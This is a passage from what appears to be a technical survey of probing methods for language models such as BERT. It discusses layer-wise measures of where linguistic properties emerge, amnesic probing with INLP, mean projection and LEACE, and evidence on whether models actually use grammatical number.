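They argue that the second result is inconclusive because the expected layer depends on how widely the gains are spread. If all 24 layers of BERT Large contributed equally, the expected layer would be 12.5, even though no layer would matter more than another. If half of the total gain came from layer 1 and the other half were spread evenly over all 24 layers, it would be 6.75. A task can therefore seem to depend on deep layers because its gains are spread out. The gains for the most semantic tasks were the most evenly spread, and evenness of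 spread followed the pipeline order almost as closely as the expected layer did (a correlation of 0.87 in absolute value).

For all eight tasks, the largest gain came within the first four layers, and for six it came at layer 1. Niu and colleagues also ranked the layers by gain for each task and compared this ranking with the layers' order in the network, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between −1 and 1. The values were all positive, ranging from 0.26 for relations between entities to 0.66 for part of speech, so gains tended to shrink with depth even for the supposedly deep tasks. The tasks seem to differ mainly in how far into the network the smaller gains continue, which is a weaker kind of order than a pipeline in which one step starts after another.

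Two further objections concern the formula. Niu and colleagues object that layer numbers give only an order, so they shouldn't be averaged. The average can mislead, since a task with equal gains at layers 1 and 23 has an expected layer of 12, the same as a task whose only gain is at layer 12. The second objection is that scores sometimes drop when a layer is added to the mix, although the probe has lost no information. The original study suggested that the new layer can make the probe overfit. Whatever the cause, the negative gains enter the sum and can produce an expected layer that doesn't exist. For example, a gain of 10 points at layer 1 and a drop of 5 at layer 4 give (10 − 20)/5 = −2.

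Niu and colleagues also re-examined the popular claim that BERT has surface information at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top, which rests on ten sentence classification tasks. The two surface tasks, sentence length and word content, peaked at layers 3 and 4. The three syntactic tasks peaked at layers 6, 7 and 9, and the five semantic ones at 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12. Across all ten tasks, the best layer correlated moderately with the claimed order (τ = 0.60), but without the surface tasks the correlation dropped to 0.27. The "semantic" label is also debatable, since those tasks include tense and whether the subject is singular or plural, which many linguists would call grammar.

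They built a probe called GridLoc, which learns for each sentence how much weight to give each token within a layer and then each layer. They trained it on BERT Base with 20 random seeds, recorded 30 stages of training for each, and got similar correlations, 0.50 over all ten tasks and 0.13 without the surface tasks. The layer with the most weight varied between sentences and between seeds. In the task of detecting two swapped words, the standard deviation of that layer's position across sentences was 2.2 layers with one seed and 0.8 with another. This variation would be expected if several layers were about equally useful to the probe.

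The choice of token was steadier. GridLoc gave most weight to the verb or its ending when predicting tense, and to the subject noun when predicting the subject's number, usually at every layer. The exception was predicting the depth of the sentence's parse tree, where prepositions received the most weight at layer 3.2 on average and nouns at layer 7.3. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that information from a single level of the pipeline can occupy different layers. But these are also learned weights, so they show which states were useful to the probe, not where BERT worked out the parts of speech.

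### Gain over the previous layer

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, measured how much each layer adds to the one directly before it. The simplest version subtracts one probe's accuracy from the next:

gain = Acc(hₗ) − Acc(hₗ₋₁)

This penalises a layer for any information it loses, so they also adapted conditional probing, with the previous layer as the baseline:

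conditional gain = Acc([hₗ; hₗ₋₁]) − Acc(hₗ₋₁)

They then set negative gains to zero and divided each layer's gain by the total, so the shares add up to 100% and tasks with different accuracies can be compared.

They used two pairs of tasks. In the first, a probe predicted part of speech, and they scored it separately on words with their most common tag and words with a less common one, such as "blind" used as a verb. In the second, a probe predicted the position of a word's parent (the word it depends on) or its grandparent. In "greed can blind foolish love", the parent of "foolish" is "love" and its grandparent is "blind". Earlier work had suggested that predicting less common tags and grandparents would need deeper layers.

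The researchers tested seven BERT models, each for one language: Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. They built the training data from 1,000 sentences per language and averaged ten runs of each probe. The table shows the layer with the highest value on each measure, averaged over the seven models.

| Measure | Most common tag | Other tags | Parent | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
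| Gain over embedding layer | 3.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Gain over embedding layer, conditional | 7.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Gain over previous layer | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Gain over previous layer, conditional | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Measured against the embedding layer, all four tasks peak around the early-middle or middle layers and the harder task in each pair comes later. Measured against the previous layer, the peaks move to the first two or three layers. The order then disappears for parents and grandparents and reverses for the tags. The shares show a little more detail:

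| Share of positive conditional gains | Most common tag | Other tags | Parent | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 23.5% | 35.4% | 19.8% | 15.7% |
| Layers 1–2 | 54.0% | 61.8% | 47.3% | 40.3% |
| Layers 1–3 | 75.7% | 76.5% | 67.1% | 61.5% |

By this measure, grandparents depend somewhat more on later layers than parents do, but the difference isn't consistent across models. The first three layers supplied 79% of the gain for parents and 57% for grandparents in English BERT, but 27% and 51% in the Hebrew model. Kunz and Kuhlmann doubt that differences between the languages can explain such contrasts, because there are so few models and their training data also differed.

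The reversal for tags occurs because the embedding already identifies the word. Accuracy on a word's usual tag therefore starts high and has little room to improve, while accuracy on its other tags starts low and can jump as soon as the first layer brings in neighbouring words. The reversal doesn't mean that BERT works out the unusual tags before the usual ones.

Kunz and Kuhlmann infer that the features contributing most to these tasks are surprisingly shallow. That fits Voita and Titov's finding that even layers with random weights gave a part-of-speech probe much of the benefit of context. One would need the same measurements on a BERT with random weights to see how much of the first-layer gain comes from what BERT has learned.

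Setting negative gains to zero also biases the shares. Only chance rises in accuracy count towards the total, so a late layer that adds nothing can still receive a share. The early layers may therefore matter even more than the table shows, particularly for the most common tags, where the real gains are small. Layer 1's share for those tags ranged from 0% in German and Turkish to 44% in Finnish.

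A gain can also be a recovery of earlier information. If a property becomes harder to read at layer 5 and easier again at layer 6, the method counts the gain at layer 6 as new information. Kunz and Kuhlmann warn that their measures assume steady progress, which could fail to hold if residual connections let information bypass a layer. Controlling for the previous layer would not help, because the property was hard to read there. In their data, the conditional and simple versions gave similar results, with average differences of 4 to 6 percentage points in the shares.

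### Modern models and the choice of word vectors

The evidence for a pipeline in newer models is limited. An earlier version of Li and Subramani's paper, titled *Echoes of BERT*, reported that modern language models keep a similar order, with syntax in early layers and discourse in later ones. The April 2026 version has a different title, covers only lexeme and inflection, and no longer makes this claim in its abstract. These changes aren't evidence against the order, but the remaining results concern only properties of single words, so they can't show whether parsing comes before semantic roles or coreference.

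Measures based on accuracy gains do not work when accuracy falls with depth, as it does for lexeme in BERT Base, because there is no overall improvement to divide among the layers. An expected layer makes sense only for a property that becomes easier to decode as the layers add context.

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, studied a different kind of order, among aspects of word meaning and use. They used linear regression to predict 58 psycholinguistic features for nearly 10,000 English words from each layer of ten models. The features include how often a word occurs, how concrete or emotionally positive people find it, and how quickly they recognise it. Five of the models were encoders, including BERT Large, and five were decoders with 14 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

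The features belong to words in general and not to a word in one sentence, so the researchers had to choose a context for the hidden states. They compared three options:

- Isolated: the word on its own.
- Template: the word in the sentence "What is the meaning of the word [word]?"
- Averaged: the mean hidden state of the word in 50 sentences from web pages.

The choice of context changed where the features seemed to be. With isolated words, the curves varied more with depth and peaked later than with either kind of context, where they stayed at 80–90% of the peak through large parts of the network. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that changing the context affected the results about as much as changing the model or its architecture, and they warn against drawing conclusions from a single method.

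Context also made the features easier to read, raising the median score by 0.11 on a scale based on explained variance. The template sentence was otherwise the same for every word, so it added no information about the word and must have changed how the model processed it. In decoders, one possible reason is that a word without context comes at the start of the text, where Gahtan and colleagues found hidden-state vectors many times longer than elsewhere.

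Tikhomirova and Wulff located each feature by calculating a centre of mass across layers, weighting each layer by how far its score exceeded the worst layer's. Subtracting the worst score removes the part that every layer shares, which would otherwise pull the result towards the middle. With averaged contexts, word frequency and similar features came earlier than concreteness, emotion and social meaning. The order of the features correlated above 0.3 between every pair of models, and above 0.7 between some pairs with the same architecture. Agreement was noisier with isolated words. Many of the 58 features are related (frequent words, for example, tend to be familiar and learned early), so they provide fewer than 58 independent tests of the order.

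The scoring method also affected where the peaks fell. The main score was a form of selectivity, the variance explained minus the variance explained after shuffling the features among the words. In the encoders, 7% of the best layers by selectivity were in the last fifth of the network, compared with 30% by explained variance alone. Explained variance was always negative for shuffled features, as low as −0.58, because the predictions were worse than guessing the average. Subtracting a negative number raises the score, so a layer can rank first partly because its probe predicts shuffled features badly. For example, a layer that explains 0.50 of the variance, with −0.10 after shuffling, scores 0.60, while one that explains 0.45, with −0.30 after shuffling, scores 0.75.

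The final layer did not do well on either score for most features, which matters to researchers who use it by default. The shared order of the centres of mass doesn't show that the models compute emotion from frequency, or that they compute it after frequency. The curves are flat, so most layers are nearly as good as the best one.

### Probing a layer's update

To test more directly what a layer adds, researchers can train the probe on the layer's update, hₗ − hₗ₋₁, instead of the accumulated state. The update excludes what the residual stream carried forward from earlier layers.

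Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used this method on abstract word patterns such as ABBA, which "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow. They trained a linear probe to identify the pattern from each layer's update using one set of words, then tested it on a second set with no words in common, so that a probe that had only memorised words would fail.

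Updates in the middle layers of Qwen3 8B gave the highest accuracy, and the identity of the visible word became harder to read at about the same depth. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the middle layers turn information about particular words into more general rules. The patterns tested were artificial, so it remains open whether middle-layer updates would also work best for part of speech or grammatical relations.

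Li and Subramani's probes on attention outputs are a partial test of where linguistic properties arise, since attention supplies only one of the two additions each layer makes to the residual stream. The probes' accuracy fell to roughly 0.2–0.4 for lexeme in the middle layers but stayed between 0.7 and 1.0 for inflection. So in many layers a probe can predict inflection from what attention adds, but that addition can be redundant because the residual stream may already contain the information.

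An update probe can also miss a layer's contribution entirely. Suppose that one number in the hidden state is the sum of a label, +1 or −1, and unrelated noise, +3 or −3, and that the next layer removes the noise:

| Label | Noise | State before | Update | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +3 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| −1 | +3 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| +1 | −3 | −2 | +3 | 1 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | +3 | −1 |

The layer can do this with a feed-forward network, because the sign of the state reveals the noise. If all four cases are equally common, the best single cut-off classifies 75% of the states correctly before the update and 100% afterwards. The update is −3 or +3 equally often for both labels, so a probe trained on the update alone does no better than chance. Measuring the gain in accuracy over the previous layer would correctly attribute 25 percentage points to this layer.

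A probe can read a property from a layer's update even when the layer removes that property from the state. This happens when the state encodes a label and the layer adds the negative of that encoding, which cancels the label in the state but leaves it perfectly readable in the update. A successful probe also doesn't show that the layer computed the property, since an attention head may have copied it from another token, where an earlier layer had already computed it.

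## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A model can encode a property that it has no use for. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the training data, they kept only sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the network choose an answer. For a second version they kept only pairs with singular subjects, and for a third only pairs with singular objects. They then probed each network for the property that had been constant in its training data, and compared it with a network trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs.

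The table shows probe accuracy for one of their networks, an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions and averages its states. Guessing gives 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors: ordinary data | Pretrained word vectors: property constant | Random word vectors: ordinary data | Random word vectors: property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
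| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

With pretrained word vectors, making a property useless for the task lowered probe accuracy by at most 2.6 points in any of the four networks tested. Accuracy fell sharply when the word vectors started out random, so much of the information came from them. Even then, accuracy stayed above chance and was almost the same whether or not the property could help with the task.

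The control is imperfect because the rule that picked out past-tense sentences agreed with the probe's labels only 89% of the time, so some variation in tense probably remained. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task, in which a network received two strings of *a*s and *b*s and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* into half of the strings at random. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks performed the task equally well, but the probe detected the *c* less accurately in them, so spare capacity seems to make a network more likely to encode information it doesn't need.

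None of these networks was a transformer. In a transformer, there is a further reason to expect unused information, because the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers added whether or not later layers use it.

### Amnesic probing

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove the property and see what happens to the model's predictions. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT Base as follows:

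1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the hidden states. If it does no better than guessing the most common label, there is nothing to erase.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until a new probe is within one point of guessing.
3. Pass the altered states to the rest of the model and measure how often it predicts the right word.
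4. Remove the same number of random directions from the original states, to see how much damage comes from deleting directions of any kind.
5. Attach the correct label to each altered state as a learned vector of 32 numbers, retrain the output step, and check whether accuracy recovers.

For a single direction w, the erasure is

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

which leaves h′ with no component along w. The repeated version in step 2 is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

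The table shows the results for the last layer. Before erasure, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly, because in this version of the experiment the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure | After random removal | After restoring labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
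| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet erasing this information did not reduce the model's accuracy at predicting words. Erasing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags reduced that accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions reduced it by fewer than five. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with the drop in word-prediction accuracy. Six properties are too few for a strong conclusion, and Elazar and colleagues advise against ranking properties by the size of the drop, since the number of directions removed varied so much.

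For four of the six properties, restoring the labels raised accuracy above its original level, because the retrained output step had the correct labels available. Adding labels to the unaltered states also raised accuracy by three to four points, so full recovery means an accuracy of about 97% or 98%. Restoring the 12 part-of-speech tags brought accuracy to this level, but restoring the dependency labels left it far below, which means that erasing them had also removed much other information.

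When BERT can see the word it has to predict, it can mostly copy it. Elazar and colleagues therefore also masked each word, so that BERT had to infer it from context. Its accuracy was 57.0% before any erasure and 33.3% after information about the 12 part-of-speech tags was erased, compared with 54.6% after random removal. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners and from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 46.7% to 35.0% on verbs. In the examples they inspected, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" where it had previously predicted "and", "of" and "a".

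This pattern makes sense because English has few determiners and conjunctions. The directions that separate determiners from other words must also largely separate "the" from other words, so erasing the category nearly erases the word. Knowing that a word is a verb still leaves thousands of candidates, so BERT must use other information to predict which one it is.

### When later layers rebuild the property

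The last layer is a special case because no layer comes after it. If researchers erase a property at an earlier layer, later layers may restore it. Elazar and colleagues tested this by erasing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags at one layer and training new probes on every layer above it.

With visible words, later probes could easily read the tags again after erasure at any of the first seven layers, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below usual. After erasure in the upper layers, the loss was 17 to 46 points. With masked words, the tags were harder to recover after early erasure. When they were erased at layer 2, probes on later layers reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, not far above the 32% from guessing.

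INLP removes only what a linear probe can extract, so the state of a visible word may still identify the word in some other form, and a later layer can work out the tag from that. This isn't possible for a masked word, because its identity isn't in the input. Neighbouring words offer further clues through attention. The researchers also left BERT's special tokens unaltered, so any information stored there could return by the same route.

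Recovery makes a null result hard to interpret. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, z, a and b, each either 1 or −1. The first, z, is a label. It equals the product ab, but can't be predicted from a or b alone. The next layer adds ab to the first number, and the output depends only on the sign of the sum.

In the unaltered model, the first number becomes z + ab = 2z. If a researcher sets it to zero before this layer, a linear probe can no longer read the label, because a linear probe cannot multiply a by b. The layer still produces 0 + ab = z, which has the same sign as 2z, so the model's output does not change, even though the erased number normally supplies half of the final signal.

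Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, likewise warn that unchanged performance does not show that information is unused, because redundant representations or alternative pathways may preserve the behaviour. This is likely to happen more often when more layers hold the property. Erasing the property again after every layer would stop the model from rebuilding it, but would also do more damage to everything else.

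The model's ability to recover erased information also affects comparisons between layers. With visible words, erasing the tags did the most harm at layer 11, where accuracy fell 41 points further than with random removal. Elazar and colleagues take this as evidence against the pipeline account, which places part of speech in the lower layers. But the model has only one layer left to recover the tags after erasure at layer 11, compared with nine after erasure at layer 3, so it could depend on part of speech equally at both layers and still show this difference. With masked words, the tags were harder to recover after early erasure, and layer 3 was among the most sensitive layers.

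### INLP, mean projection and LEACE

A drop in performance is ambiguous too, because the erasure may have removed more than the property. How much more depends on the method.

INLP removes one direction per label in every round. With 41 dependency labels, 19 rounds produce 779 directions, more than the 768 dimensions of BERT's hidden states. Probes in later rounds fit what little signal is left, so their directions become increasingly arbitrary.

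Mean projection needs no trained probe and only one round. For each label i, it calculates

wᵢ = (mean state of words with label i) − (mean state of all other words)

and removes all of these directions at once. Afterwards, every label has the same mean state. A linear probe's average score for a label depends only on that label's mean, so each possible answer now gets the same average score whatever the true label is. As in the XOR example, convexity then implies that the probe can't achieve a lower cross-entropy than it would by ignoring the state, at least on the data used to calculate the means.

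LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also makes the means equal, but with the smallest possible average squared change to the hidden states. It finds that change by accounting for how the dimensions vary together. Belrose and colleagues, who invented LEACE, proved that it leaves no linear information about the labels.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment with all three methods. The table shows the percentage of visible words that BERT predicted correctly after each removal, compared with 94.1% before. The random figures show the result of removing the same number of directions, chosen at random.

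| Property | INLP | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

For dependency labels, INLP did less harm than random removal, which by the rules of amnesic probing provides no evidence that BERT uses them, but the comparison is badly matched. In a space of 768 dimensions, 779 random directions almost certainly span the whole space, so removing them reduces the hidden state to zero and the output step predicts the same word every time. INLP's directions overlapped, and removing them reduced the rank of the data (the number of independent dimensions it occupies) by 629, from 739 to about 110. The other experiments in these two studies that removed more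 than 768 random directions also gave 4.67%, as one would expect if nothing was left. Neither the 8.7% after INLP nor the 4.7% after random removal is therefore much evidence about whether BERT uses dependency labels.

For the 45 part-of-speech tags, the INLP test supported opposite conclusions about the same model, depending on when INLP happened to stop. In the original experiment, it stopped after 585 directions, and random removal did far less harm than erasure. In the repetition, it stopped after 765 directions, and random removal did more harm than erasure.

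Mean projection and LEACE removed 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties. Removing that many random directions had almost no effect, but erasing the properties lowered accuracy every time. Restoring the correct labels brought accuracy back to about 97% with both methods. After INLP, restoring them brought it to only 87% for dependency labels. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run for each experiment, but gaps as large as those for the 45 tags are unlikely to be due to chance.

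Even the two gentler methods give different estimates of the effect's size. Both reduced a probe's accuracy on dependency labels to 14.3%, close to the 11.4% from guessing. But BERT lost 14.6 points in word prediction after mean projection and only 7.3 after LEACE. If both methods erased the same linear information, about half of the loss from mean projection probably came from other changes to the state. In that case, the LEACE figure is the better estimate of how much dependency labels contribute to word prediction, though it may still be too high.

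When words were masked, using LEACE to erase dependency labels lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 48.2%, and erasing the 45 tags lowered it to 37.6%, while the random comparisons stayed near 56.5%. This is better evidence that BERT uses the erased information, since it had to predict the missing word.

Random removal doesn't control for correlated features, which can make the results of erasure misleading, as they can with ordinary probing. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a set-up designed to make it as easy as possible for a probe to learn only the concept's own features. The trained probe still gave weight to other features, so removing its direction would alter those too.

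Suppose the first coordinate of a two-dimensional state encodes whether a noun is plural and the second encodes whether it is animate. The two properties are correlated in the training data, so a probe for number learns the direction w = (2, 1). Erasing this direction changes a state of (0, 1), which contains only animacy, to (−0.4, 0.8). The animacy signal shrinks by a fifth, and a false number signal appears. A state of (1, 0), which contains only number, becomes (0.2, −0.4), so some of the number signal survives and a false animacy signal appears. If a second round erases the remaining direction, both properties disappear. Erasing a random direction would not selectively affect these properties, so a researcher using it as a control would wrongly attribute any damage to the loss of number.

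### Grammatical number in BERT

The evidence of use is stronger when the behaviour depends directly on the property. A verb must agree with its subject in number, so a model that reliably chooses between "goes" and "go" in "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies" needs the information that "boy" is singular. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) used INLP to erase number from BERT's states on Wikipedia sentences of this kind, one layer at a time, at either the subject noun or the masked verb.

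An ordinary linear probe could read the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, but the effects on agreement were very different. The drops in accuracy are listed below in percentage points.

| Layer where number was erased | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the noun | 32 | 27 | 28 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At the masked verb | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

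Removing random directions caused a drop of at most one point above layer 0. From layer 9 upwards, the noun's number was still perfectly readable, and erasing it cut a probe's accuracy by about 40 points but made no difference to the verb. By then BERT had already passed the information on, and agreement no longer depended on what remained at the noun. The model might still use it for something else, such as predicting the noun itself.

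At layer 8, erasing grammatical number at the noun lowered accuracy by four points, while erasing it at the masked verb had no effect. The information must still have been somewhere in BERT, since it predicted the right verb. Either both positions held a usable copy, or other words did.

Lasri and colleagues blocked attention between words and found evidence that most of the information from the noun reached the masked verb indirectly, through other words. Blocking attention in a single layer had almost no effect. When they stopped the verb from attending to the noun across layers 6 to 10, accuracy fell by about 10 points. When they stopped every word from attending to the noun across layers 2 to 8, it fell by up to 40 points.

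They also found that nouns and verbs encode number along different directions. Erasing the verb directions at the noun did no harm, nor did erasing the noun directions at the masked verb. This is a better control than removing random directions, because the swapped directions also carry linguistic information. It shows that the damage from erasing the matching directions isn't simply due to deleting directions that matter to some word.

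A single probe trained on both nouns and verbs could read number almost perfectly in each. Erasing the probe's directions at the noun affected agreement, but erasing them at the masked verb had little effect. So a probe can be highly accurate at a position with directions that the model hardly relies on there.

### Replacing a property instead of erasing it

Erasure tests whether a model needs some information, while activation patching tests whether changing that information is enough to change the output. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one sentence, takes the part of the hidden state that encodes the information, and inserts it while the model processes another sentence. Barez and colleagues note that the result can depend on which layer, component and token the researcher chooses.

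Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used this approach on Pythia 70M, a decoder with six layers. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a short list of active features, on the output of each attention and feed-forward step. They then exchanged the values of features that mark plural nouns within pairs such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees". The model's preference among 367 pairs of singular and plural verbs shifted accordingly. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

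Removing a plural feature from "dogs" changed the verb more than adding it to "dog", and features for singular nouns had less effect than those for plurals. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default. They also found that more features distinguished plural nouns than affected the verb, so some number information did not measurably affect agreement.

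Even a successful intervention on a feature doesn't prove that the model uses it. Raising one feature in the fifth layer at the last word reliably made the model favour plural verbs. But in unaltered runs on sentences like the ones above, that feature followed the number of "woman" rather than "dog", so the model was not using it to make the main verb agree. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore recommend also checking that a feature takes clearly different values in the contexts where it is supposed to matter.

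### Steering a probe's answer

Li and Subramani also altered hidden states, but measured the effect with their own linear probe. To turn a past-tense form into an *-ing* form, they subtracted the mean state of past-tense forms from that of *-ing* forms, v = μ_ing − μ_past, and added λv to the state of a word such as "jumped". With λ = 5, the probe usually predicted *-ing* in most models, and they describe inflection as highly steerable and causally controllable.

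The result follows largely from how the probe works. Let d be the difference between the probe's weights for the two categories, so that d·h measures how strongly it prefers *-ing*. Adding λv changes this preference by

λ d·v = λ (average preference for *-ing* words − average preference for past-tense words)

If the probe separates the two categories on average, the term in brackets is positive. If v keeps its original length, the change equals the average gap between the categories when λ = 1 and five times that gap when λ = 5. The probe's prediction would change even if no later layer used the information.

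Steering worked less well in the middle layers of models whose states varied mostly along a few directions, although probe accuracy there stayed high. In DeBERTa V3 Large, steering suddenly became less effective about three quarters of the way through the network. These results describe how the category means relate to the probe's weights at each layer. Testing whether the model uses inflection would require passing the altered state through the remaining layers and examining the words it predicts, as in the experiments on agreement.

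### Wording that matters where words are hard to read

Poor probe accuracy doesn't show that a property has little influence, either. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, shared wording made distractors look closer than paraphrases most often in the middle layers, where a linear probe was least accurate at identifying tokens.

The apparent conflict may arise because the two measurements test different things. The probe must identify one token from the entire vocabulary using the state at that token. The comparison with paraphrases and distractors represents each whole sentence by either the average of its token states or the last one. Shared words can bring two sentences closer even if the states no longer distinguish each word from similar alternatives.

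The distance between hidden states is also not a behaviour of the model. It matters directly to tools that compare texts by their hidden states, such as BERTScore, which scores summaries. In 64% of cases, BERTScore rated a text that reused the summary's words without summarising the document at least as highly as the real summary. But the model's own later layers may not treat hidden states the way these tools do.

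*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* comes closer to testing behaviour, with an experiment on model editing. The researchers changed a single fact in a model's weights, then gave the model prompts about unrelated facts that should have stayed the same. The edit changed the most likely next token for 57% of prompts worded like the edited fact, compared with 49% of prompts worded differently. The edited answer appeared among the 50 most likely tokens in 8.5% of cases with similar wording and 4.3% of cases with different wording.

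Wording therefore affects what an edited model predicts. The editing test did not compare layers, so it can't show that the middle layers are responsible. Showing that would require removing the shared wording at each layer and measuring the model's predictions.
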